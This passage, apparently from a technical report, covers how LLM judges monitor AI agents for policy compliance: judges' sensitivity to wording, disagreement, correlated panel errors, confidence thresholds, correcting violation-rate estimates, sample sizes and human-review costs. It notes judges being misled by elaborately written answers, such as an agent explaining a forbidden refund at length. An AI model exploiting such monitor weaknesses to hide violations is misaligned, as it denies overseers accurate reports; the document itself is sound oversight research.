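A more direct version of the third test compares the rates of excess flips on clear and ambiguous traces. The rates were 2.7% on clear traces and 3.8% on ambiguous ones for GPT-5.4 mini, 3.3% and 4.0% for Claude Haiku, and 3.7% and 3.3% for DeepSeek. Wording changed verdicts almost as often on clear traces as on ambiguous ones, so a flip is weak evidence that the policy is unclear about a case.

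### A composite score

Weng and colleagues combine the three tests into a Policy Invariance Score:

score = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U))

E is the excess flip rate for equivalent rewrites (or 0 if negative), D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the expected direction, and U is the unreasonable share. For DeepSeek, the sum in the outer brackets is 0.4 × 0.035 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.43 = 0.143, which gives a score of about 0.28.

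About 90% of DeepSeek's deduction comes from U, the hardest component to interpret. Sol scores lower than GPT-5.4 mini (0.54 versus 0.70) even though it had fewer excess flips. This is partly because only half of GPT-5.4 mini's labelled traces were clear, so it had fewer chances to make unreasonable flips.

The researchers acknowledge that the weights reflect their own view of how serious each failure is, and they chose the multiplier of 5 so that the worst result would be near zero. With a multiplier of 2, DeepSeek would score 0.71 and move from the "Unreliable" band to "Moderate". The study also reports the components separately, and these are more useful than the combined score.

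The scores also depend on the policy. On a second policy with a different structure, GPT-5.4 mini went from the lowest excess flip rate of the four small judges to the highest (6.1%), and DeepSeek's score rose to 0.66. An organisation should run the tests on its own policy. The rewrite test needs only eight judge calls per trace, but people have to confirm that the rewrites are equivalent, which takes longer for a policy with hundreds of clauses.

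### Different models, same rules

Two models can also disagree about the same wording. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour. Each model judged whether each of 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied.

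Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two judges, was 0.42.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The judge o3 found no false statements and passed it. Claude flagged it, judging that the omission of well-established theories conflicted with the rules on factual accuracy. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to differing interpretations like this one rather than oversights. No judge was consistently the strictest, so adjusting one judge's threshold wouldn't make them agree.

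These figures probably overstate the disagreement in routine compliance work. The researchers had language models write requests that force a choice between competing values, and the Model Spec contains broad principles as well as specific rules. The responses were also text, not tool calls.

When a policy has several clauses, a judge also needs a way to combine them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied lists of principles meant to explain which of two chatbot responses people prefer. One method gave a model the whole list and asked for a decision. The other had a model apply each principle separately and then took a majority vote. The two methods agreed on only 73% of response pairs.

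That 73% compares a language model with a mechanical vote, not two language models. Clifford and colleagues tested different models separately and found that when two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 72% of the time. Repeated runs of one model agreed 80.5% of the time, so inconsistency within a single model could account for much of the apparent disagreement between models.

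Compliance rules are usually easier to combine than preferences, because one clear breach is enough for a violation. They become harder to combine when clauses conflict or one contains an exception to another. Im proposes turning each clause into a check on individual events in the trace and setting apart the clauses that are open to interpretation. This would at least show how the clauses are combined, whereas a judge that reads the whole policy combines them by its own method.

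### Clearer rules and fixed ways of reading them

Models that judge compliance can interpret the same rule differently. Courts face a similar problem, and they limit it with conventions for reading statutes. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

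He et al. then gave the judges one of 12 instructions on how to read a rule, such as keeping narrowly to its text or reading it broadly in light of its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, judges without an instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most. But the best instruction varied by rule, and only a few instructions helped with a rule about acting "solely for humanity's benefit". A company could find suitable instructions by testing several on its most disputed clauses.

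The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model judged conversations under each of the 12 instructions, as if it were 12 readers, and another model revised each rule to reduce their disagreement. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all the readers agree and 1 if they split evenly between two answers. On 5,000 new conversations, entropy for five rules fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

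These are large improvements, but some of the revised rules require less than the originals. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose torture" and other cruelty, while the revised version only prohibits responses that "promote or condone" it. A neutral answer about medieval punishments arguably breaks the original rule but clearly complies with the revised one. Even so, most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

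The same shortcut could do real damage in a service policy. "Get the customer's explicit approval before any charge" might become "Do not charge a customer who has objected". Judges would find the new rule easier to apply, but it would permit charges that the customer never approved. He et al. acknowledge that consistent verdicts needn't match what the rule's author intended, so the policy's owner should approve any rewrite. The 12 readers were also all the same model with different instructions, so other models or people might still disagree.

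### Panels and shared errors

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes, as with human reviewers. But if three judges all get the same 10% of cases wrong, the majority verdict is also wrong on those cases, and every wrong verdict is unanimous.

Judge models are likely to make the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods. The judges on a panel also usually get the same prompt and the same version of the trace, so a fact missing from the trace can mislead all of them.

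Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority answer counted as correct. The number of independent votes to which a panel is equivalent is:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise n above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

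The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the judges by accuracy or using the Dawid-Skene model closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them.

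Kohli deliberately included items that divided the human annotators, so some of the "errors" are readings that many people share. But item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap. Kohli's test didn't involve agents or policies, but in Hua and colleagues' study of agent insurance, a committee of three frontier models missed four of the five violations that people found in office tasks.

A panel of judges might be less sensitive to wording than a single judge. Weng and colleagues found that any two of the small judges had less than 20% of their flipped traces in common, but they didn't test a panel. Until a panel is tested, it is sensible to send cases on which its members disagree to a person, while keeping unanimous cases eligible for the random sample for human review.

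### Worked examples in the prompt

Adjudicated cases can show a judge how the organisation interprets its policy. In *DRIP-R*, the benchmark built on Amazon's return policy, Borkakoty and colleagues had people agree on scores for 30 conversations, then put five in the judge's prompt as examples and tested the judge on the other 25.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge, GPT-5.4, came within one point of the human score for 84% of ratings. This is a lenient measure, since a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every score except 1 and 5. The judge identified the type of outcome, such as a full refund or a replacement, in only 56% of conversations, although it had seven types to choose from. Both figures are for the judge when it was given the examples, so they don't show how much the examples helped.

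A team can measure how examples affect its judge by running the judge with and without them on cases that aren't in the prompt. The examples should include near-identical cases with opposite labels, such as a refund just under a limit and one just over it. If every example is a violation, the judge may simply become stricter.

### Letting the judge abstain

A judge can also pass uncertain cases to a person. The simplest approach is to ask the judge how confident it is and accept only verdicts above a threshold, but models' stated confidence can be a poor guide. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge decided which of two stories was more similar to a third. When it reported low confidence, it agreed with people about as often as expected by chance, so low confidence was a useful warning sign. But it reported the highest confidence on most items, including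 some that the human annotators found hard, and on those hard items it agreed with them only about two-thirds of the time.

Assuming that a judge's confidence is accurate can fail badly. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4's accepted verdicts were supposed to match people's at least 85% of the time. When the threshold for accepting verdicts was set as if GPT-4's confidence were accurate, every run on two of the four datasets missed this target. Confidence scores learned from data did much better.

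Setting the threshold from human labels is safer. Suppose people have labelled 200 cases. The judge's confidence is at least 95% on 120 of them, and three of those verdicts are wrong (2.5%). Its confidence is at least 80% on 170, and 14 of those verdicts are wrong (8.2%). A team that tolerates a 5% error rate would choose the higher threshold and send the other 80 cases to people. With only three errors in 120 verdicts, the true error rate could still be as high as 7%. For comparisons between two responses, *SCOPE* (2026) describes a statistical method for keeping the error rate of accepted verdicts below a chosen level.

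A judge can also return a shortlist of answers. The method in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) finds a small set that very probably contains the answer people prefer. It picks a single answer from that set only if it can certify the choice, and otherwise abstains or escalates. For compliance, a shortlist containing both "complied" and "violated" would go to a reviewer, who can find out whether the policy is ambiguous or the judge failed to apply it.

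Letting a judge abstain when it is unsure won't remove all the effects of wording, because the judge can be confident under two wordings of the same policy and still give opposite verdicts. A limit on overall errors is also a poor target when violations are rare, since a judge can meet it by confidently passing everything. The limit should instead apply to the share of violations that the judge passes, which a team can estimate only if its labelled sample contains enough violations.

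## Estimating the violation rate from an imperfect judge

A judge can read every episode an agent handles, but the share it flags can be far from the violation rate. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 episodes, of which 100 (1%) are violations. A judge that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant episodes would flag 90 violations and 495 compliant episodes, or 5.85% of the total.

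| | Violation | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Judge passes | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 5.85% of episodes, almost six times the true rate. Its sensitivity (also called recall) is 90%, and its specificity, the share of compliant episodes it passes, is 95%. However, its precision is only 90/585, or about 15%.

The flagged rate also understates changes in the agent's behaviour. If violations doubled to 2%, the flagged rate would rise only from 5.85% to 6.7%. If violations stopped, the judge would still flag 5% of episodes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For this judge, the two rates are equal only when a third of episodes contain violations.

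When violations are rare, false alarms distort the flagged rate much more than misses do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks the platform's rules. To limit this distortion, Pinterest tunes its prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping sensitivity above a set level. The system labels posts, but the same arithmetic applies to agents' actions.

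### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If an organisation knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the flagged rate to the true one. The flagged cases are the violations the judge catches plus the compliant cases it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

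true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%, which is the true rate.

The judge that Mishra and colleagues compared with human labels in *PROBE* is a harder case. It flagged 159 of 207 instances (76.8%), including 38 of the 42 violations, and passed 44 of the 165 compliant instances. Its sensitivity was therefore 90.5% and its specificity 26.7%:

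true rate = (0.768 + 0.267 − 1) / (0.905 + 0.267 − 1) = 0.0348 / 0.1714 ≈ 20.3%

This equals the rate that people found (42 of 207) only because all three inputs come from the same 207 instances, so the match is not evidence of how well the correction would work on new cases.

The correction would probably work badly here, because dividing by 0.171 multiplies any error in the flagged rate by almost six. If the judge flagged 80% of a new batch, the corrected rate would be 39%, but if it flagged 73%, the result would be below zero. With the judge in the first example, which has a denominator of 0.85, a one-point error in the flagged rate moves the estimate by only 1.2 points.

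The sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, and a confidence interval has to allow for that. Lee and colleagues give this variance for the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the fraction of the n judged cases that were flagged, θ is the corrected violation rate, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. People have labelled m₀ compliant cases and m₁ violations to estimate Se and Sp. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples.

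Even if the *PROBE* judge were run on an unlimited number of new cases, so that the first term was zero, the corrected rate would still have a 95% margin of error of about 33 percentage points either way. If the 207 human labels were a random sample, they alone would give a margin of 5.5 points.

Even a fairly good judge can be worse than no judge when violations are rare. In the example with 1% violations, a team that wanted a margin of error of half a percentage point would need about 10,000 human labels to measure the judge's error rates precisely enough, but only about 1,500 to estimate the violation rate directly from human labels. For the judge to be worth using in this way, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below about 0.7%.

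Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot responses. Human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than any of the corrected judges, although the judge did better on an easier benchmark. Between 95% and 99% of the corrected intervals contained the true rate, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Pinterest reports the uncorrected rate by default. Dobi and colleagues' rule of thumb is to correct it once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, the false-alarm rate (5%) is 85% of the measured rate (5.85%), well above that threshold.

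### Prediction-powered inference

Another method is to have people label a random sample, measure the judge's average error on it, and subtract that error from the judge's overall rate. This is called prediction-powered inference. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, present GLIDE, a free software library for it, and give the basic estimator:

estimate = (mean of f over N judged cases) + (mean of y − f over n labelled cases)

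The judge's verdict f is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and y is the human label on the same scale. If the labelled cases are separate from the N others, the variance is:

variance = (variance of f)/N + (variance of y − f)/n

Suppose a judge flags 1,300 of 10,000 episodes, or 13%. People label another 400 chosen at random and find 40 violations. The judge missed four of these and wrongly flagged 18 compliant episodes, so the mean of y − f is (4 − 18)/400 = −3.5%. The estimate is 13% − 3.5% = 9.5%, with a margin of 2.4 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 10% with a margin of 2.9 points.

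The estimate is lower than 10% because the judge flagged 13.5% of the labelled sample but only 13% of the other episodes. The sample seems to have had a slightly higher rate of violations than the rest, and the estimate uses the judge's verdicts to correct for that.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = (mean of y) + λ × (mean of f over the N judged cases − mean of f over the n labelled cases)

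A weight λ of 1 gives the basic estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight in this example is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 9.7% with a margin of 2.0 points. To get the same margin without the judge, people would have to label about 860 episodes instead of 400.

With a large enough sample, the best weight keeps a bad judge from making the estimate less precise, but the judge still adds little information. If N is very large, combining the judge's verdicts with n human labels gives about the same precision as n/(1 − r²) human labels alone, where r is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. For the judge in the opening example, with 1% violations, r² is only 0.13, so 100 labels with the judge are about as precise as 115 without it. The basic estimator would have almost five times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone.

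### The R-Judge case study

Merad and colleagues tested these methods on the 568 conversations in R-Judge, one of the two collections that Weng and colleagues used. Experts had labelled each conversation for whether the agent's behaviour posed a security risk, and found a risk in 52.5% of them. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 65.5%. According to GLIDE's *Case Study*, Cohen's kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.57. These figures imply that the judge caught about 92% of the risky conversations and wrongly flagged about 36% of the safe ones.

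The researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels, estimated the risk rate, and repeated this 1,000 times with different labels visible. Intervals based on the judge alone were narrow but centred 13 points too high, and they contained the true rate far less often than they should have. Intervals that combined the judge with the 100 labels contained the true rate about as often as intended. At the 90% confidence level, these combined intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than intervals from the 100 labels alone, a precision that would otherwise have required between 143 and 157 labels.

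The best result came from choosing labels separately within each of the collection's five domains, such as finance and programming. Labelling more of the cases where the judge reported low confidence also worked, but it did no better.

This is good evidence that the method corrects a biased judge. The saving would be much smaller in a service where violations are rare. If the judge had the same error rates on traffic with 1% violations, it would flag 37% of episodes, and 100 human labels combined with its verdicts would be about as informative as 101 human labels alone. Another limitation is that the judge's prompt covered safety issues in general and contained no company policy.

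GLIDE's code drops any conversation for which the judge returns no verdict. This had little effect here, but a deployed judge might refuse to assess the most sensitive episodes, and dropping those could hide violations. A team can instead count a missing verdict as a flag, since the method allows any fixed rule for f.

### Labels that are not a random sample

Prediction-powered inference fails badly if people label only the episodes the judge flags. In the example with 1,300 flags, about a third are false alarms. If all 400 labels came from flagged episodes, the mean of y − f would be about −33%, and the estimated violation rate would be −20%. A negative rate is obviously a mistake, but if half the labels came from flagged episodes, the error would be smaller and harder to notice.

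A weighted random sample also works. Pinterest samples more heavily from posts that another model scores as risky. Across three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample six- to elevenfold compared with sampling by views alone.

Favouring risky cases too strongly makes the estimate worse, because a few unlikely selections then carry very large weights. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as the narrowed one. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing cases into groups and then favouring risky cases within each, which gives some protection if the scores are unreliable.

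### Error rates that change

The Rogan-Gladen correction can use older labels, even from a period with a different violation rate, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the correction remained accurate when the labelled set and the new cases had different true rates, while the basic prediction-powered estimator became biased. This makes it attractive to measure those two values once and reuse them.

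However, a new version of the agent can change the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge in the opening example has a specificity of 95% on the old agent but 93% on a new one that writes longer messages. Both agents break the rules in 1% of episodes. The judge flags 7.83% of the new agent's episodes. Correcting this with the old specificity gives (0.0783 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 3.3%, so the new agent appears to break the rules more than three times as often as the old one.

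*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) derives a general formula for this bias and cites an analysis of agents that operate websites. In that analysis, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful episodes among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, since longer episodes probably differ in other ways. In the paper's own simulation of four agents, a correction that used the same pair of error rates for every agent was wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random human audits of each agent's episodes kept the average error of every agent's estimate below 0.3 points.

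Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that using the same judge error rates for two real models answering biology exam questions could produce a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. For one judge, the denominator of the correction was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's denominator, and the difference between the two denominators, before relying on a comparison.

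A change to the policy or the judge can also shift the error rates. After a policy change, the team has to measure them again on labels that match the new text. If a provider updates the judge model, the human labels remain valid, but the team has to run the new judge on the same cases. Pinterest fixes the model version where it can and regularly sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. When the measured rate jumps, the company relabels the same items and has experts check the violations that contributed most before it accepts the rise as real.

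Some kinds of episode may have no human labels. Ameur and colleagues suggest reporting a range in this case instead of assuming that the judge's usual error rates apply. In one of their examples, which estimates a success rate, nobody had labelled the long episodes, which made up 20% of the total. The short episodes contributed 44.5 percentage points to the overall rate, so the true rate had to be between 44.5% (if every long episode failed) and 64.5% (if every one succeeded). The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the judge's error rates on short episodes to the long ones gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below that range.

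A 95% interval is designed for one look at the data, so a team that checks every week and reacts to the first alarming interval will eventually raise a false alarm. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of episodes and recalculated the interval after each episode. Ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 54% of streams, compared with 99.5% for confidence sequences, which are wider intervals designed for repeated looks. GLIDE includes a monitor of this kind, but it averages over the whole history, so it responds slowly when violations suddenly increase after a long period with few of them.

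### How many cases a rare violation needs

If the true rate is θ, the chance that n random cases contain no violations is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, n ≈ 3/θ, so 300 cases without a violation rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. The team needs more cases if it finds any violations:

| Violations found | Cases needed to rule out a rate above 1% | Above 0.5% | Above 0.1% |
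|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 950 | 4,750 |
| 3 | 775 | 1,550 | 7,750 |

These are minimums and will often be too small. If the agent's true violation rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 has only a 22% chance of containing no violations. At the same true rate, a team with a sample of about 2,000 can accept up to 12 violations and has roughly an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1%.

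Estimating a rate takes more cases than bounding it. Dobi and colleagues use this approximation for a rare rate θ and a 95% margin of h:

n ≈ 1.96² × θ / h²

For a rate of 1%, a margin of 0.5 percentage points requires about 1,500 cases, and a margin of 0.2 points requires about 9,600. The margin relative to the estimated rate depends on the number of violations in the sample. About 15 violations give a margin of half the estimated rate, and about 100 give a margin of a fifth. A sample with unequal weights needs more cases than the formula gives.

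Merad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that GLIDE's standard intervals need at least 50 labels per group, which is far too few for rare violations. If the true violation rate is 1%, about 60% of samples of 50 would contain no violations, and the team would learn nothing from those samples about how many violations the judge misses. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes choosing the number of human reviews in advance from the precision the study needs, and assigning more of them to the kinds of case where the judge predicts human ratings poorly.

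### Strict and lenient rates

All these intervals describe sampling error. They assume each human label is correct, and collecting more labels can't resolve ambiguity in the policy. Guerdan and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct the judge, so it inherits any arbitrary choices people made when more than one label was reasonable. Merad and colleagues list disagreement between human experts as a problem that GLIDE does not yet handle.

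A simple solution is to calculate the rate twice. The lenient rate counts a case as a violation only if it violates the policy on every defensible reading, while the strict rate also counts the cases that the policy does not settle. Suppose that 16 of the 40 violations in the earlier sample of 400 were really unsettled cases, such as certificates issued without a change to the booking:

| Human label | Judge flagged | Judge passed | Total |
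|---|---|---|---|
| Violated | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Policy does not settle it | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Complied | 18 | 342 | 360 |

The judge flagged 13% of the 10,000 other episodes, as before. The team applies PPI++ once with y = 1 for the unsettled cases and once with y = 0:

| Reading | Violations in sample | Best weight λ | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 24 of 400 | 0.39 | 5.8% | 3.9% to 7.7% |
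| Strict | 40 of 400 | 0.63 | 9.7% | 7.7% to 11.7% |

The judge gets less weight under the lenient reading because it flagged most of the unsettled cases, which then count as false alarms.

With ten times as many judged episodes and ten times as many labelled ones, each margin would shrink to about 0.6 points. But the gap of about four points between the two rates would remain until the policy's owner clarified the rule. Averaging the rates to 7.8% would hide that gap and give a figure that isn't the estimate under either reading.

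The two rates can also rank agents differently. Suppose a new version of the agent has a lenient rate of 7% and a strict rate of 8%. It breaks clear rules more often than the old version but gets into unsettled situations much less often. Reporting only the strict rate would show an improvement, while reporting only the lenient rate would show a decline.

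## What labelling and adjudication cost

A language model can judge an episode for a few cents, while having two people read it costs several dollars, and settling a disagreement between them costs more. The cost of compliance labels therefore depends mainly on how many episodes an organisation sends to people.

### The cost formula

monthly cost = Ej + Crtw + Cdpsw + U

- Ej is the judge's bill: E episodes at a price of j per verdict.
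- Crtw pays for first reviews. C is the number of cases that people review, r the number of reviewers per case, t the hours each review takes and w the hourly wage.
- Cdpsw pays for adjudication. Reviewers disagree on a share d of the cases, and p people then spend s hours each on a ruling.
- U is upkeep, such as new labels after a policy change.

Each case that people review costs w(rt + dps) on average, where w is the hourly wage, r is the number of reviewers, t is the hours each reviewer spends on a case, d is the share of cases on which they disagree, p is the number of people who rule on a disagreement, and s is the hours each of them spends on it. With a wage of $40 an hour, two reviewers at 10 minutes each, disagreement on 26% of cases, and two people spending half an hour on each ruling, the average is 40 × (0.333 + 0.26) = $23.73.

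### The price of a verdict

A set of 240 verdicts on full transcripts of simulated customer service cost Im $0.64 from GPT-4.1 mini, $3.06 from GPT-4.1 and $6.96 from GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about 0.3, 1.3 and 2.9 cents per verdict, with two model calls for each. The models read the policy document for only half the verdicts, so a judge that always reads it would cost somewhat more.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured fees for judging shorter texts, such as two answers to the same question. GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18 per 1,000 judgments, twice as much as Sol. If Astra also costs twice as much as Sol on agent traces, an Astra verdict would cost about 6 cents.

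Other traces can cost far more to judge. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting errors in multi-agent systems, cites an average fee of $1.80 per trace for an earlier dataset, whose makers used o1, an older reasoning model. The fee ranged from $0.37 to $4.14 depending on the system that produced the trace.

### How long people take

No study cited here timed reviewers who were labelling production episodes for policy compliance. The nearest measurements come from research on agents' errors:

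- Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, report about 20 minutes per trace for τ-bench's retail tasks and 30 minutes for coding tasks. The reviewers only checked steps that a judge had already flagged, so reading a trace from scratch might take longer.
- For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three people spent 84.3 hours finding the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Over 184 traces, that is 27.5 minutes of human time per trace.
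- For *TRAIL* (2025), a dataset of detailed error labels, one person spent about 35 minutes on a trace and four others then verified the labels for 20 minutes each. Ma and colleagues put the total at 115 minutes.
- In *Memento No More* (2025), someone who already knew the task needed about 5 minutes to read a failed trace and identify the mistake.

The length of the trace explains some of this range. Im's transcripts had a median length of roughly 2,000 words. *SearchAuditor* (2026) studied agents on long web searches, and its failed traces averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, very roughly 50,000 words. Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed places where the agent might have gone wrong, and one annotator then checked each proposal against the trace. This saves reading, but the annotator may miss an error the model didn't flag.

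Pay figures are harder to find. *TRAIL*'s annotators, who had expertise in computer science, earned $12.66 per trace. Each trace took 30 to 40 minutes, so they earned about $19 to $25 an hour. A company's own specialists would probably cost more, especially with taxes and overheads included.

### One million episodes

Suppose an agent handles a million episodes in a month, a judge at Sol's price reads them all, and people review the 5% it flags.

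| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1,000,000 × 2.9 cents | $29,000 |
| First reviews | 50,000 cases × 2 people × 10 minutes × $40 an hour | $667,000 |
| Rulings | 13,000 cases × $40 | $520,000 |
| Total | | $1,216,000 |

The judge accounts for 2% of the total. Its price and the 26% rate of disagreement come from Im, and the other values are assumptions. Replacing 10 minutes per review and $40 an hour with Pisupati and colleagues' 20 minutes and a wage of $20 an hour, near the bottom of *TRAIL*'s range, leaves the cost of first reviews unchanged. At 20 minutes and $40 an hour, first reviews cost $1.33 million.

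The 26% may be too high, because Im chose many of the episodes because automated evaluators disagreed about them. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, two annotators disagreed on only 1% to 11% of traces, depending on the agent. But they were judging whether the agent had finished its task, which is probably easier than judging compliance. If annotators disagreed on 10% of cases, rulings would cost $200,000. If the company instead asked all three of Im's questions and adjudicated every episode with any disagreement, as Im did, 52% of episodes would need rulings, which would cost about $1.03 million.

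The flag rate affects the total cost most, and 5% is optimistic for this judge. Without the policy, Sol failed 20% of the episodes that people considered fully correct. If it flagged 20% of a million episodes, reviews and rulings would cost about $4.7 million. GPT-4.1 mini failed only 4% of Im's episodes, but it missed nearly all the forbidden changes. OpenAI's internal monitor raised fewer than one moderate-severity alert per 10,000 trajectories. At that rate, a million episodes would produce at most 100 cases for review, costing about $2,400.

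### What a random sample buys

Reviewing a random sample of 2,000 episodes costs about $47,000 on the same assumptions. The sample is large enough to estimate the rate of a common violation, but it misses nearly all the individual violations. If 1% of episodes are violations, there are 10,000 in the month and the sample contains about 20. The company can refund those customers or correct those records, but it doesn't know which other customers to contact.

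If the judge catches 60% of the violations, the $1.2 million review finds 6,000 of them, at about $200 each. That is a poor use of money if a typical violation is an improper $50 certificate, unless the findings also help prevent later violations. It may be well worth the money if a typical violation exposes someone's medical records. A company can limit full review to the kinds of action where a mistake could do serious harm, and use the random sample for the rest.

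Running a judge on only some of the episodes can also make the sample more informative. The judge in the earlier example catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant episodes. Running it on the 2,000 labelled episodes and 20,000 others costs about $640. If 1% of episodes are violations, combining its verdicts with the human labels adds as much information as reviewing about 270 more cases, which would cost $6,400. But in a test on question-answering systems, *The RAT* (2026) found that large volumes of verdicts from judges with many false alarms could not replace even a modest number of human labels.

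### Upkeep

Suppose a company keeps 1,000 adjudicated cases for testing, and a policy amendment affects 80 of them. Relabelling those 80 costs about $1,900 at $23.73 each, while rerunning the judge on all 1,000 costs $29. Finding the affected cases also takes time.

A new version of the agent adds another expense because the old traces no longer show how the agent behaves. Im suggests running the agent on the same tasks after each new build, applying the coded check, and having people review only the cases whose result has changed. This is cheap, but it misses new kinds of error that leave the check's result the same, such as changing the wrong booking.

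Im also advises organisations to budget for the answers each evaluator needs. Specifying whether a type of request calls for a data change takes much less work than writing out the correct final data for every task.

### Coded checks first

Coded checks cost almost nothing to run, so it makes sense to apply them before paying for anything else. How much they save depends on whether the company accepts their flags, their passes or both without further review. Im's check was right on 24 of its 30 flags but missed more than half of the wrong data decisions, so a company could reasonably use such a check to find violations without a judge, but would still need to review the episodes it passes.

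People can also write an expected result once and apply it many times. For *Silent Failures*, a dataset described by Ma and colleagues, an expert defined the correct sequence of steps for each of 637 prompts, and a program used these sequences to label 5,169 traces, or about eight per prompt. Real customers rarely send identical requests, so a deployed service would have to group them by type. The method could also wrongly flag an agent that took a different but permitted route.

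### Escalating doubtful verdicts

A cheap judge can decide the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to an expensive one. Li and colleagues tested this with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no written reasons. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments. It passed 31% of 1,610 pairs of answers to GPT-6 Astra. The combination cost 41% as much as GPT-6 Astra alone and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate.

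The saving was smaller on harder work. On 570 pairs from two new sets of tasks, JEV escalated 74% to GPT-6, and the two together matched GPT-6's accuracy for a quarter less than its fee. JEV did well when the answer was stated in the text and worse when it had to reason, as in code or logic. Judging compliance often requires applying a clause to facts in the tool results, so the saving there is probably closer to this smaller figure.

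Some errors get through because the cheap judge gives a wrong verdict with high confidence. When JEV's confidence was at least 90%, it was wrong on 1.8% of ordinary pairs and 5.7% of difficult ones. In another test, the rate rose from 1.5% to 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborately written. An agent that explains a forbidden refund at length might mislead a judge in the same way. Li and colleagues recommend setting the confidence threshold cautiously, using labelled cases from the same task. When they did this with about 100 labels, the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy fell from about 45% to about 5%.

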